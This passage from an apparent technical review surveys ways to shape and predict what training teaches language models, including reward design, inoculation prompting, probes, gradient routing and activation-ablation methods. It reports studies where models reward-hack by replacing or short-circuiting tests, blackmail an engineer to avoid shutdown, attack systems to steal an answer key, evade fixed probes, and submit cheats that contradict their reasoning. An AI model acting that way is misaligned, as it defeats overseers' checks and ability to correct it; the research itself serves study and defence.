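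Forecasting can still be possible despite the jumps, as long as the forecaster examines the exact checkpoint that the developer will train. Wen and colleagues chose two checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, one trained on 4.5 trillion tokens that had done consistently well on their simple tests, and one trained on 4.9 trillion that had done badly. They gave both the same further training. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and the later one scored 29.8%. When the researchers started the model's reply with the beginning of a harmful answer, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of the time and the later one 21%.

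The simple tests therefore identified the better starting point without any fine-tuning, and none of the other checkpoints the researchers tried beat it. But the researchers had picked two checkpoints that stood out on most of the tests, and few checkpoints do. Results on different tests were often only weakly related. Even for two sets of film reviews, the correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43. For a typical checkpoint, a developer would need a test close to the behaviour they want to predict.

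## Writing an objective that leaves fewer possible outcomes

A developer who can't forecast what training will produce can try to narrow the possibilities by changing what training rewards or which cases it covers. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats both the loss and the training data as stand-ins for what the developer wants, and either can be a poor stand-in.

### Wrong reward, wrong lesson

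*Reward hacking* happens when a model gets its reward in a way the developer didn't intend. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, measured it in a four-billion-parameter model. They trained the model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, then sampled 1,024 solutions to each problem in AIME 2024, an American competition. About 58% of the problems had at least one solution with the right answer, but only 26.7% had one that reached it by sound reasoning.

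Some of the unsound solutions contained what the researchers call a miracle step, in which the model gets stuck and then writes the correct answer without deriving it. It had probably memorised many of these answers. When the researchers made it answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other unsound solutions.

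In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is right, but more than one aim fits the training data. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging the obstacles competently. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the test and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%.

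Regrading the training runs by hand would distinguish the two failures. A careful grader would find the unsound solutions, but even a perfect grader would have found nothing to correct in the CoinRun agent's behavior during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws the same distinction and calls the first failure goal misspecification.

The failures can also combine, as in what researchers at OpenAI call *reward-seeking*, where a model learns to pursue whatever it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model looks exactly like one that has learned the intended aim.

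### Adding cases where the aims disagree

The obvious remedy for CoinRun is to move the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in the level.

It is harder to predict how many such cases a developer needs. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, so the mouse could learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. Ordinary training taught it to go to the cheese only when about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The corresponding figures for the other two kinds of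 maze were about 10% and 1%.

Rare cases can fail to correct a wrong aim. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may never correct it. The researchers prove more generally that some policy that follows the wrong aim will count as good enough if the share of cases that separate the aims is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

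They propose selecting mazes by *regret*, the gap between the best possible score on a maze and the mouse's score. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it is elsewhere, so the program picks mazes with the cheese elsewhere more and more often until the mouse changes its behaviour. The developer doesn't need to know what the rival aim is. In the tests where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods they tried succeeded when only 1% of the original mazes had it elsewhere.

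The most advanced version worked in all three kinds of maze with as few as 0.001% of such cases. But it calculated the best possible score by solving each maze exactly, which nobody can do for most real tasks. When it had to estimate that score from the mouse's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated maze. All the methods also need a reward that is correct in the rare cases, and the developer may have thought about those cases least.

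### Marking the working

No choice of problems would have fixed the mathematics model, because its reward ignored the reasoning. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows how badly a single score for a whole answer can assign credit to its steps. In 1,000 solutions from an eight-billion-parameter model, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with the right answer were wrong but were rewarded as much as the correct ones, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with a wrong answer were correct but were penalized as much as the mistakes.

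Mang and colleagues replaced the reward for the final answer with a score for the whole solution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a smaller model learned to apply it, scoring each solution from 0 to 10. The share of AIME problems with at least one sound solution rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The number of unsound solutions with correct answers that contained miracle steps fell from 175 to 50.

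The new reward is a closer but still imperfect proxy for sound reasoning. In the researchers' tests of the marker, 17.6% of the solutions that got the right answer and full marks were unsound. About 21% of the AIME problems had a correct answer among the samples but no sound solution, compared with 31% before. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed working. The marker also stays fixed while the model trains against it, so it may undervalue valid methods it hasn't seen.

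The method needs a stronger model to write the marking schemes. Gemini also judged which solutions were sound in the final test, although a check by human annotators found no bias towards the new model.

### Training on reasons

Marking schemes work when someone can say what a good answer contains. To guide a model's conduct in situations nobody has anticipated, a developer can instead try to teach it the reasons behind the rules. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic on fictional dilemmas in which Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

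They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in similar dilemmas, but misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. These answers explained why the model declined to misbehave, and training on them cut misconduct to about 3%.

A smaller dataset that resembled the test much less did at least as well. In it, a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. Before training, Sonnet 4 itself rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without that rewriting, misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader audit than the models trained on dilemmas resembling the test.

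In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation, and pretraining includes a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

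There is good evidence that explanations help, but the experiments don't isolate their effect, because rewriting an answer to fit the constitution can improve its judgement as well as its reasons. A developer also can't work out from a written specification which other values will shift, since Liu and colleagues found that descriptions of values barely predicted this. And Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

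### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding. They gave a model information, either in its prompt or in documents it trained on, about ways to cheat, such as ending a program with a success code before its tests can fail. They then used RL to train it on real coding environments where those tricks worked. Changing the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable reduced this other misbehavior.

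The technique is called *inoculation prompting*. Two papers introduced it under the same title in October 2025. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the one subtitled "Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment", sketches a mathematical explanation. In a simple version, the strength of a trait under ordinary prompts after training is

strength before + k × (strength that training rewards − strength the training prompt already produces)

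where k is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose a model's flattery is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and training rewards a level of 0.9. With an ordinary training prompt, k is 1 and flattery rises to 0.9. If the prompt asks for flattery and already produces 0.8, training has to add only 0.1. With a k of 0.5, flattery under ordinary prompts rises to just 0.15.

The same formula implies that inoculation can also limit gains in wanted traits. If accuracy starts at 0.5 under both prompts and training rewards 0.9, the model reaches 0.9 with the ordinary prompt but only 0.7 with the inoculation prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence that a fixed training prompt can make both wanted and unwanted traits depend on the prompt. It proposes adding clean examples under ordinary prompts.

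Inoculation also doesn't remove the unwanted trait. In the other *Inoculation Prompting* paper (2025), researchers trained a model on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The model showed no broad misalignment under ordinary prompts, but it did when told "You are evil". Some misalignment also returned with "You write insecure code" and even with "You write secure code". A developer who tested the model with ordinary prompts and predicted good behaviour would have been right only for similar prompts.

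The method works better when the prompt produces the trait, but safety-trained models often refuse. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that several prompts failed to elicit the bad behaviour they were meant to cover. After trying ten rewordings of one prompt, the researchers settled on "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce the Anthropic result with open models. The models usually learned to cheat, but the cheating spread inconsistently to other misconduct. In two runs of a seven-billion-parameter model that differed only in the random seed, one model framed a colleague 65% of the time in a test and the other 39%. On Betley and colleagues' questions, the same two models gave misaligned answers only 2.5% and 3.5% of the time.

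Golechha and colleagues also compared six training prompts. The model learned to cheat with all of them, and models trained with inoculation prompts showed the most misconduct on two of the tests. This is evidence against treating inoculation as a dependable fix, but it is inconclusive because those runs included a drift penalty that seems to have kept misalignment low anyway, leaving less for inoculation to prevent.

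A later experiment at Anthropic suggests that cheating learned in training can spread to some situations and not others. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that the researchers knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key, which it had never done before this training. But it appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader and no way to gain reward by misbehaving. Predicting its behavior would therefore require knowing whether a situation looks graded to the model.

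### Penalties on the weights

All these remedies change the data or the scoring of outputs, but an objective that scores only outputs gives the same score to all networks that compute the same function. In the two-unit network from earlier, for example, the units' contributions, a₁w₁ and a₂w₂, had to add up to 1, and any split was a perfect solution. To favor some of these solutions over others, a developer can add terms that score the weights directly.

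*Weight decay* amounts to adding a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. A common *sparsity penalty* uses the sum of their absolute values instead, which tends to push weights to exactly zero. A third option penalises the squared distance from the starting weights. If the penalties are so weak that they only affect which of the perfect solutions is best, the best network under each one has the following form.

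| Penalty | Weights within a unit | Split between the units |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any pair with the right product | Any |
| Squared weights | Equal in size | Any, as long as neither contribution is negative |
| Absolute weights | Equal in size | One unit contributes everything, but it can be either |
| Squared distance from the start | Fixed | 0.932 and 0.068 |

Weight decay rules out a pair like 100 and 0.01, and also a split of 5 and −4. But it doesn't distinguish one unit contributing the whole total, with two weights of 1, from two units contributing half each, with four weights of about 0.71, because the squares add up to 2 either way. The sparsity penalty favors the single unit, because the absolute values add up to 2 in that case and 2.83 in the other. It still can't determine which unit that will be, and neither can any other penalty that treats all units alike, because swapping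 the units leaves the penalty unchanged.

The distance penalty can, because it refers to particular starting values. Its split is almost the same as the one gradient flow reached, 0.931 and 0.069. This prediction also doesn't depend on the update rule, provided training reaches the minimum. Without the penalty, the sign-based rule ended at a different split, 0.77 and 0.23.

Each of these terms trades some accuracy for predictability. If the developer adds 0.005 times the sum of the squared weights to the objective, the two-unit network stops at an output of 0.99 instead of 1. In larger networks, weight decay can also make the solution easier to interpret, as it did in modular addition by removing the leftover frequencies. Weight decay has less influence on how far behaviour spreads, as the probit lines showed.

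With language models, developers more often penalise drift in the outputs, measured by the KL divergence from the original model. This makes the new model's behaviour easier to predict from the original's on the kinds of text where they measure the divergence. But Mukherjee and colleagues found that the penalty barely affects how many weights change.

A drift penalty may also make a model harder to monitor. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty slowed the learning of cheating but usually didn't prevent it. In one pair of runs with similar rates of cheating, the model trained with the penalty had substantially more cases where its written reasoning didn't match what it did. Typically, it worked on an honest solution in its reasoning and then submitted a cheat. The researchers don't claim a general effect from so few runs.

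### Training against a probe

An objective can also score activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a property, such as dishonesty, from a model's activations. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained language models to lower a probe's score. A simple linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results and a constant to get a score z, with positive values indicating the unwanted property. The loss for each token is

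max(0, 1 + z)

so a score of 0.4 costs 1.4, a score of −0.2 costs 0.8, and anything at or below −1 costs nothing. The researchers also penalised drift on ordinary requests.

Models trained against a fixed probe learned to evade it. The probe loss went to zero, but harmfulness on a standard test stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' activations had crossed the probe's boundary, but the models still complied with harmful requests, so anyone relying on the probe's score at that point would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

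The researchers then updated the probe after every training step, using a fixed set of labelled examples and the model's current activations, and harmfulness now fell sharply. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-14B, honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of probes, while the model's other abilities stayed about the same.

But a probe doesn't specify what the model should do instead. At the checkpoints the researchers selected, models trained against harmfulness probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" is a delicious dish. Many other responses were garbled. The objective made harmful answers less likely but didn't make their replacements predictable, a problem the honesty experiment didn't have.

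Critics of this kind of training, including the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, worry that it teaches models to evade the tools researchers use to inspect them. Training against fixed probes is a clear example. However, after models were trained against updated probes, newly fitted probes could still separate harmful from harmless text, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the original models' 0.88 and 0.89. For dishonesty, the new probes' AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99. These results are encouraging, but the main check used labelled examples similar to those used to train the probes, so it is weaker evidence that a new probe would catch the trained model's own misconduct. A developer who wants an independent check should keep some measures out of training.

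### How far coverage reaches

The CoinRun agent learned to find coins anywhere after training on a fifth of the level, but training doesn't always generalise so broadly. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model that behaved in two ways. As "Alice", it answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. At first it used each name about half the time. The researchers then rewarded only correct answers to A questions.

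The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on B questions, although the questions differed only in their labels. In a version with six labels, training on any three taught the model to refuse the other three. In another version, the labels were years. After training on tasks from 2025, the model underperformed on those from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 didn't help with 2027.

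They explain this with a model in which training changes only how often each policy appears. If policy i has probability wᵢ and earns an average reward rᵢ, and R is the average over all policies, then the policy's logit (the number that determines its probability) changes at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

Policies that earn less than the best reward eventually disappear. If two policies tie for the best reward, the one that was more likely at the start grows faster, so the choice between them depends on the starting model rather than the objective. This example is artificial because the researchers planted both policies. But *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that when two aims lead to the same best behaviour throughout training, the trained agent may pursue the wrong one elsewhere.

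An objective can determine a model's behaviour in the cases it covers, if the reward is correct for those cases and training succeeds. For other cases, *Alignment via Generalization* suggests holding back whole requirements from training, not just examples, and testing whether the model meets them anyway. If it does, that would be evidence that the model had learned more than the requirements it trained on.

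The same test wouldn't determine how the model meets those requirements internally. Even a reward for sound working depends only on the text, so a model could recall an answer and then write a valid derivation for it. Penalties on weights and activations constrain the model's internals more directly, but they rule out particular solutions without specifying which of the others the model will learn.

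## Restricting where training can make changes

A developer can also decide before training which parts of a model may change. This partly determines which parameters will change, but the developer still has to find out how those changes will affect the model's behaviour.

### Freezing layers

The simplest restriction is *freezing*. The developer chooses some layers to train, and the optimiser skips the others, so their weights cannot change. A frozen layer can still contribute to new behaviour if earlier layers pass it different activations.

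Which layers to freeze depends on the behaviour. In the experiments described earlier, for example, training only the last layers limited the spread of unsafe advice but not of flattery.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA freezes all the original weights and trains a small addition, called an *adapter*, to each chosen matrix. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. For an adapter of rank 8, the developer adds a matrix A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and a matrix B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Given an input x, the layer now computes

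Wx + B(Ax)

A and B hold 32,768 weights each, or 65,536 together, which is one for every 256 weights in W. Removing them restores the starting model exactly. If the developer merges the adapter into W, nearly all of W's 16.8 million stored values can change.

Training few weights limits how many independent directions the change can have, but not how many inputs it affects. At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so for an input x the adapter adds b × (a·x) to the layer's output. If most conversations produce activations with a large component along a, and adding b makes answers more harmful, these 8,192 numbers can affect answers on every subject.

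Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that smaller adapters can cause more misbehaviour outside the training task. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on Betley and colleagues' insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 10.4% of the time with a rank-1 adapter, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. In a separate comparison over four random seeds, the rate was 3.4% at rank 32 and 0.3% when they trained every weight.

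They suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn a separate solution for insecure code, so it uses a misaligned "persona" direction already in the model. At rank 32, the weight changes were 3.7 times as concentrated along this direction as expected by chance. However, the changes were not concentrated along a second persona direction, which they built without using the misaligned answers.

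The pattern is not a general rule. The results for different ranks come from single runs, and the rank-64 adapters also fitted the training data better than the rank-1 adapters. Two smaller Qwen models had low misalignment rates at every rank. Training every weight of the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice instead of code made about 22% of its answers misaligned. A developer therefore can't use the number of trainable weights to predict how far a behaviour will spread.

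### Gradient routing

Freezing and LoRA apply the same restriction to every training example. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed choosing the restriction separately for each example. The developer labels the data that teach a particular ability and lets those data update only a chosen region of the network. If the network learns the ability mainly in that region, the developer can later remove the ability by deleting the region.

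The method puts a mask on some of the network's activations:

masked activation = m × activation + (1 − m) × copy of the activation that passes no gradient

Masking doesn't change the activation's value, so the network's output is the same for any m. But backpropagation multiplies the gradient through that activation by m. Setting m to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 stops the gradient.

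In the two-unit network from earlier, the units started with contributions of 0.30 and 0.02, and the target was 1. Suppose the developer sets m to 0 for unit 1's contribution and to 1 for unit 2's. The output is still 0.32 and the error is still −0.68, but both of unit 1's weights now have a gradient of zero. Training continues until unit 2 contributes 0.70, while unit 1 stays at 0.30. Without the mask, unit 1 ended up contributing 0.93. Because the developer confined the learning to unit 2, deleting that unit removes all of it.

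Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty to keep the numbers small. A second network that received only the half for 5 to 9 could redraw those digits but not 0 to 4.

They then trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 words and word fragments related to virology to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these units raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and 1.69 on virology text. A little further training on ordinary text repaired most of this damage. After the model had also retrained on two virology examples, its loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. The virology ability was therefore partly separate,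 but deleting the units didn't by itself produce a usable model.

### Why unlabelled data may settle in the same region

The main argument for gradient routing over simply deleting the data labelled as unwanted is that routing can work when many of the labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues call the proposed reason *absorption*. Once training on labelled data has created useful features in the chosen region, the model also uses those features on related unlabelled data, so training on that data is less likely to create similar features elsewhere.

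In the two-unit network, an unlabelled example with the same target of 1 changes nothing after routing, because the output is already correct. If an unlabelled example has a target of 1.2 instead, both units can change. Each unit's contribution grows at a rate proportional to a² + w². Before routing, this sum was 0.61 for unit 1 and 0.05 for unit 2, so unit 2 would have received 8% of the first change. Routing raised unit 2's sum to 1.40, so it now receives 70%.

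Unit 2 would receive 70% of the change whether or not the developer wanted to remove what the example teaches. In a real network, the region has to respond mainly to the unwanted kind of data, or deleting the region will also remove useful learning.

Language models show some evidence of absorption. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's activations, yet that position also became associated with words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model on English and Spanish stories and routed the Spanish to a small set of weights. When they turned off the masks and measured the gradients, they found that, relative to the weights' size, Spanish text mainly affected the Spanish weights. The two languages had more similar effects on the remaining weights, so the separation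 was incomplete.

### Larger models and missing labels

Shilov and colleagues masked the gradients of the weights instead of those of the activations, because masking activations can leave some of a unit's weights free to change. In the two-unit network, a mask on w₁x, between unit 1's two weights, would stop w₁ from changing but not a₁, so labelled data could still affect unit 1. In deeper networks, an activation mask also alters the gradients that reach earlier layers.

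Their method treats the data in three ways.

1. For examples labelled as the subject to be removed, run the whole network but update only the reserved weights.
2. For examples labelled as something else, set the reserved weights to zero during the calculation, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
3. For unlabelled examples, run and update the whole network as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

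In one test with the bilingual stories, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Filtering out the labelled Spanish instead would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. The proportion that leaked into the other weights fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

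The researchers also tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Labels for whole articles are imprecise, since an article about medicine may contain a lot of biology. At the same loss on general subjects, their model had less knowledge of biology than a model trained without the biology articles, and less than one trained without the biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. Their method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general loss.

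Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models with up to five billion parameters. They added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the Lisp programming language, so that a developer could switch each subject on only for approved users. They scored a model on each subject by the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss, so a score of 0.6 means the model does as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The score doesn't fall to zero when a subject is removed, because general text teaches much of the language that every subject uses.

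When every example was labelled, gradient routing performed about as well as training a separate model on filtered data for each combination of subjects. So did a simpler method, which trained a model on general text, froze it, and then trained a LoRA adapter for each subject. When the researchers removed half of the labels in an experiment with an 800-million-parameter model, the average score on removed subjects was 0.60 with gradient routing and 0.85 with either filtering or LoRA. Filtering and LoRA both treated the unlabelled examples as general text. A developer with complete and correct labels may therefore not need gradient routing.

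### When the monitor misses some cheating

Missing labels cause a different problem in reinforcement learning, because a model can learn to do whatever the labelling system misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested this with Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return a program containing the solution, along with a test, and it earned a reward if the program passed. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or solving an easier puzzle. The researchers' monitor could detect only the first cheat.

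When training penalised the cheating that the monitor detected, the model stopped replacing the test. But it learned to remove the rule instead, which it did in about 26% of its answers. A developer relying on the monitor would have thought the cheating had stopped.

Ward and colleagues then added two adapters to the model, one to keep and one to discard. Their method, GRAFT, has four main steps.

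1. Let the model answer with both adapters switched on, and leave the reward unchanged.
2. If the monitor flags an answer, use it to update only the adapter to be discarded. Otherwise, update both.
3. Alongside this, train the adapter to be kept on its own, on coding problems that offer no way to cheat.
4. After training, remove the adapter to be discarded.

Before the researchers removed the adapter, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers. Removing it cut cheating of all kinds to nearly zero, and the model's puzzle-solving rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before this training. When the researchers updated both adapters on every answer and removed one at the end, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

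The result may depend on the flagged form of cheating being easy to learn. The model was already earning the reward by replacing the test, so it had little to gain from the forms the monitor missed, which never became common. In some experiments with a much smaller model, undetected cheating continued throughout training, but GRAFT still reduced it. Absorption could explain the reduction, although Ward and colleagues did not find the clear separation in gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

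GRAFT can also fail. If the model starts cheating in every answer, training has no honest answers to reinforce. Useful learning can end up in the discarded adapter, and cheating that the monitor misses may not depend on that adapter at all. In two of the six small-model experiments, success at the intended task fell to near zero when the researchers did not separately train the adapter they meant to keep.

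### Removing a direction during training

Gradient routing lets the model learn an unwanted behaviour in a part of the network that can be deleted. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to keep the model from learning the behaviour.

1. Find a direction v in the model's activations that seems to represent the unwanted concept, and scale it to length 1.
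2. Every time the model processes a training example, replace the activations h with h − (h·v)v, which have no component along v.
3. When training ends, stop removing the direction and test the model normally.

For example, if h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h·v is 2, and subtracting 2v from h leaves new activations of (0.8, −0.6). Starting from h + v, which is (2.6, 1.8), gives the same result. Moving the activations along v therefore can't change the loss, so the gradient doesn't push earlier layers to do it. The model can still learn the same behaviour through another direction, or in layers after the removal.

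According to Drake and Eberstadt, CAFT reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. It was less effective against the traces that narrow training leaves in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers used it to remove five directions in the middle layer, but substantial traces remained in every model.

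Restricting where training can make changes can also prevent the model from learning the intended task. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed a group of persona directions while training a 14-billion-parameter model to give bad advice. Misaligned answers on other subjects fell from 27.7% to zero, compared with 27.5% when Nadaf removed random directions. But the model's score for giving the bad advice it was trained on also fell, from 0.90 to zero. Reckless advice on one subject may depend on the same directions as reckless behaviour in general. If a useful skill shared directions with an unwanted trait, removing those directions could prevent the model from learning the skill.

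Nadaf also tried to stop weights from changing along the same directions, without removing anything from the activations. This had almost no effect on misalignment, which was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. The two experiments trained different sets of weights, so they aren't exactly comparable, but restricting weights can't be assumed to have the same effect as restricting activations.

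Pushing the activations away from a direction is also different from removing it, and can increase the behavior it was meant to prevent. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed amount of the persona direction while training every weight of a model on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model. They think the model compensated by moving further along the direction.

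### Penalising features instead

A gentler option is to let the model use the unwanted directions but penalise any increase. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy made misaligned by bad financial advice. From the features that differed, they chose 20 that could produce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the copy. For a feature that misalignment strengthens, the penalty is

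λ × max(0, new value − original value)²

If a feature's value was 0.5 in the original model, a rise to 0.8 adds a penalty of 0.09λ, and a fall adds none. For features that misalignment weakens, the penalty applies to falls instead.

The same 20 features worked for other kinds of bad training data. Across six domains, a strong penalty cut misalignment by an average of 93%, while performance on the trained task fell by about 4% and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. These side effects were much smaller than in Nadaf's experiment.

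The penalty applied at layer 20 of 32, so training could work around it by changing later layers. When the researchers froze those layers, misalignment from training on financial advice fell from 38% to 3%, with hardly any increase in incoherence.

But misalignment gradually returned with more passes through the training data, even with strong penalties and the later layers frozen. A new search found other features at layer 20 that could produce misalignment. Penalising these as well kept it lower, but the developer could find them only after penalising the first set had failed.

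### Networks built from separate or readable parts

Some architectures separate subjects from the start. DEMix, an earlier design, gives each subject its own block of hidden units and runs only that block on the subject's text. Roland and colleagues found that it performed poorly when some subjects had little data, because each block had to learn basic language separately. They avoided this by running a large shared block on all text and adding small modules to it. DEMix also did badly with missing labels in Cloud and colleagues' tests, because the block for the unwanted subject never runs on unlabelled text and so can't absorb anything from that text.

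Weight-sparse transformers are designed to have parts that people can understand, but the developer doesn't assign subjects to those parts. The developer forces most of the weights to zero throughout training, which leaves each unit with few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the circuits for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. Disabling the units in these circuits severely harmed performance on the tasks, so the models depended on them.

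*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds explanations for a substantial share of the individual non-zero weights in weight-sparse models, but not for those in an ordinary model. Weight-sparse models are less capable, however, and the paper describes them as retaining only "some" ability to model language. One proposed compromise is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate between their activations, so that researchers can study the sparse model to learn about the ordinary one.

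Sparsity makes it easier to find out what a weight does after training, but the developer can't use it to predict which weight will take on a given function.

### What the developer has to know beforehand

| Method | What the developer needs before training | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | A choice of layers | The trained layers produce the unwanted behaviour anyway |
| LoRA | A rank and a choice of matrices | A small change affects answers on every subject |
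| Gradient routing | Labels for some of the unwanted data, and a region to receive it | Unwanted learning settles elsewhere, or useful learning settles in the region |
| CAFT | A direction that represents the unwanted concept | The task needs that direction, or training finds another |
| BLOCK-EM | Features found by comparison with a misaligned copy | Longer training finds other features |
| Weight sparsity | The share of weights to keep | The model is less capable |

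Developers can use freezing, LoRA and weight sparsity without knowing what might go wrong, but these methods don't target any particular behaviour. The other methods do, so the developer has to foresee the problem, at least roughly.

Gradient routing would have been hard to use against the original case of emergent misalignment. Every training example contained insecure code, so labelling them all would have removed the trained skill along with its side effects. CAFT and BLOCK-EM suit that case better because they let a developer block general signs of misalignment without guessing which dataset will cause them.

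Subliminal learning would be harder for these methods, since it may offer neither suspicious examples to label nor a known trait to block.

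## Inspecting the trained model and testing the inspection

After training, a developer can compare the model with its earlier version, a practice researchers call *model diffing*. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens it to version control, which lets programmers review the changes to a program without rereading all of it.

Several groups have tried their methods on models trained to believe false facts about baking cakes. To make such a model, researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that treat the facts as true, then fine-tune on them. One of the false facts is that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Because the researchers know what the training taught, they can check whether a method would have revealed it to someone who didn't know.

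### Comparing weights

The method that takes the least compute is to subtract the old weights from the new ones. For the cake model, the result would probably be a long list of small differences, since supervised fine-tuning usually changes most stored values. A developer could see which layers and matrices changed most, but couldn't tell from the list that the changes had anything to do with cakes.

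The weight difference is more useful as a whole, because a developer can apply only part of it:

weights = original weights + q × (trained weights − original weights)

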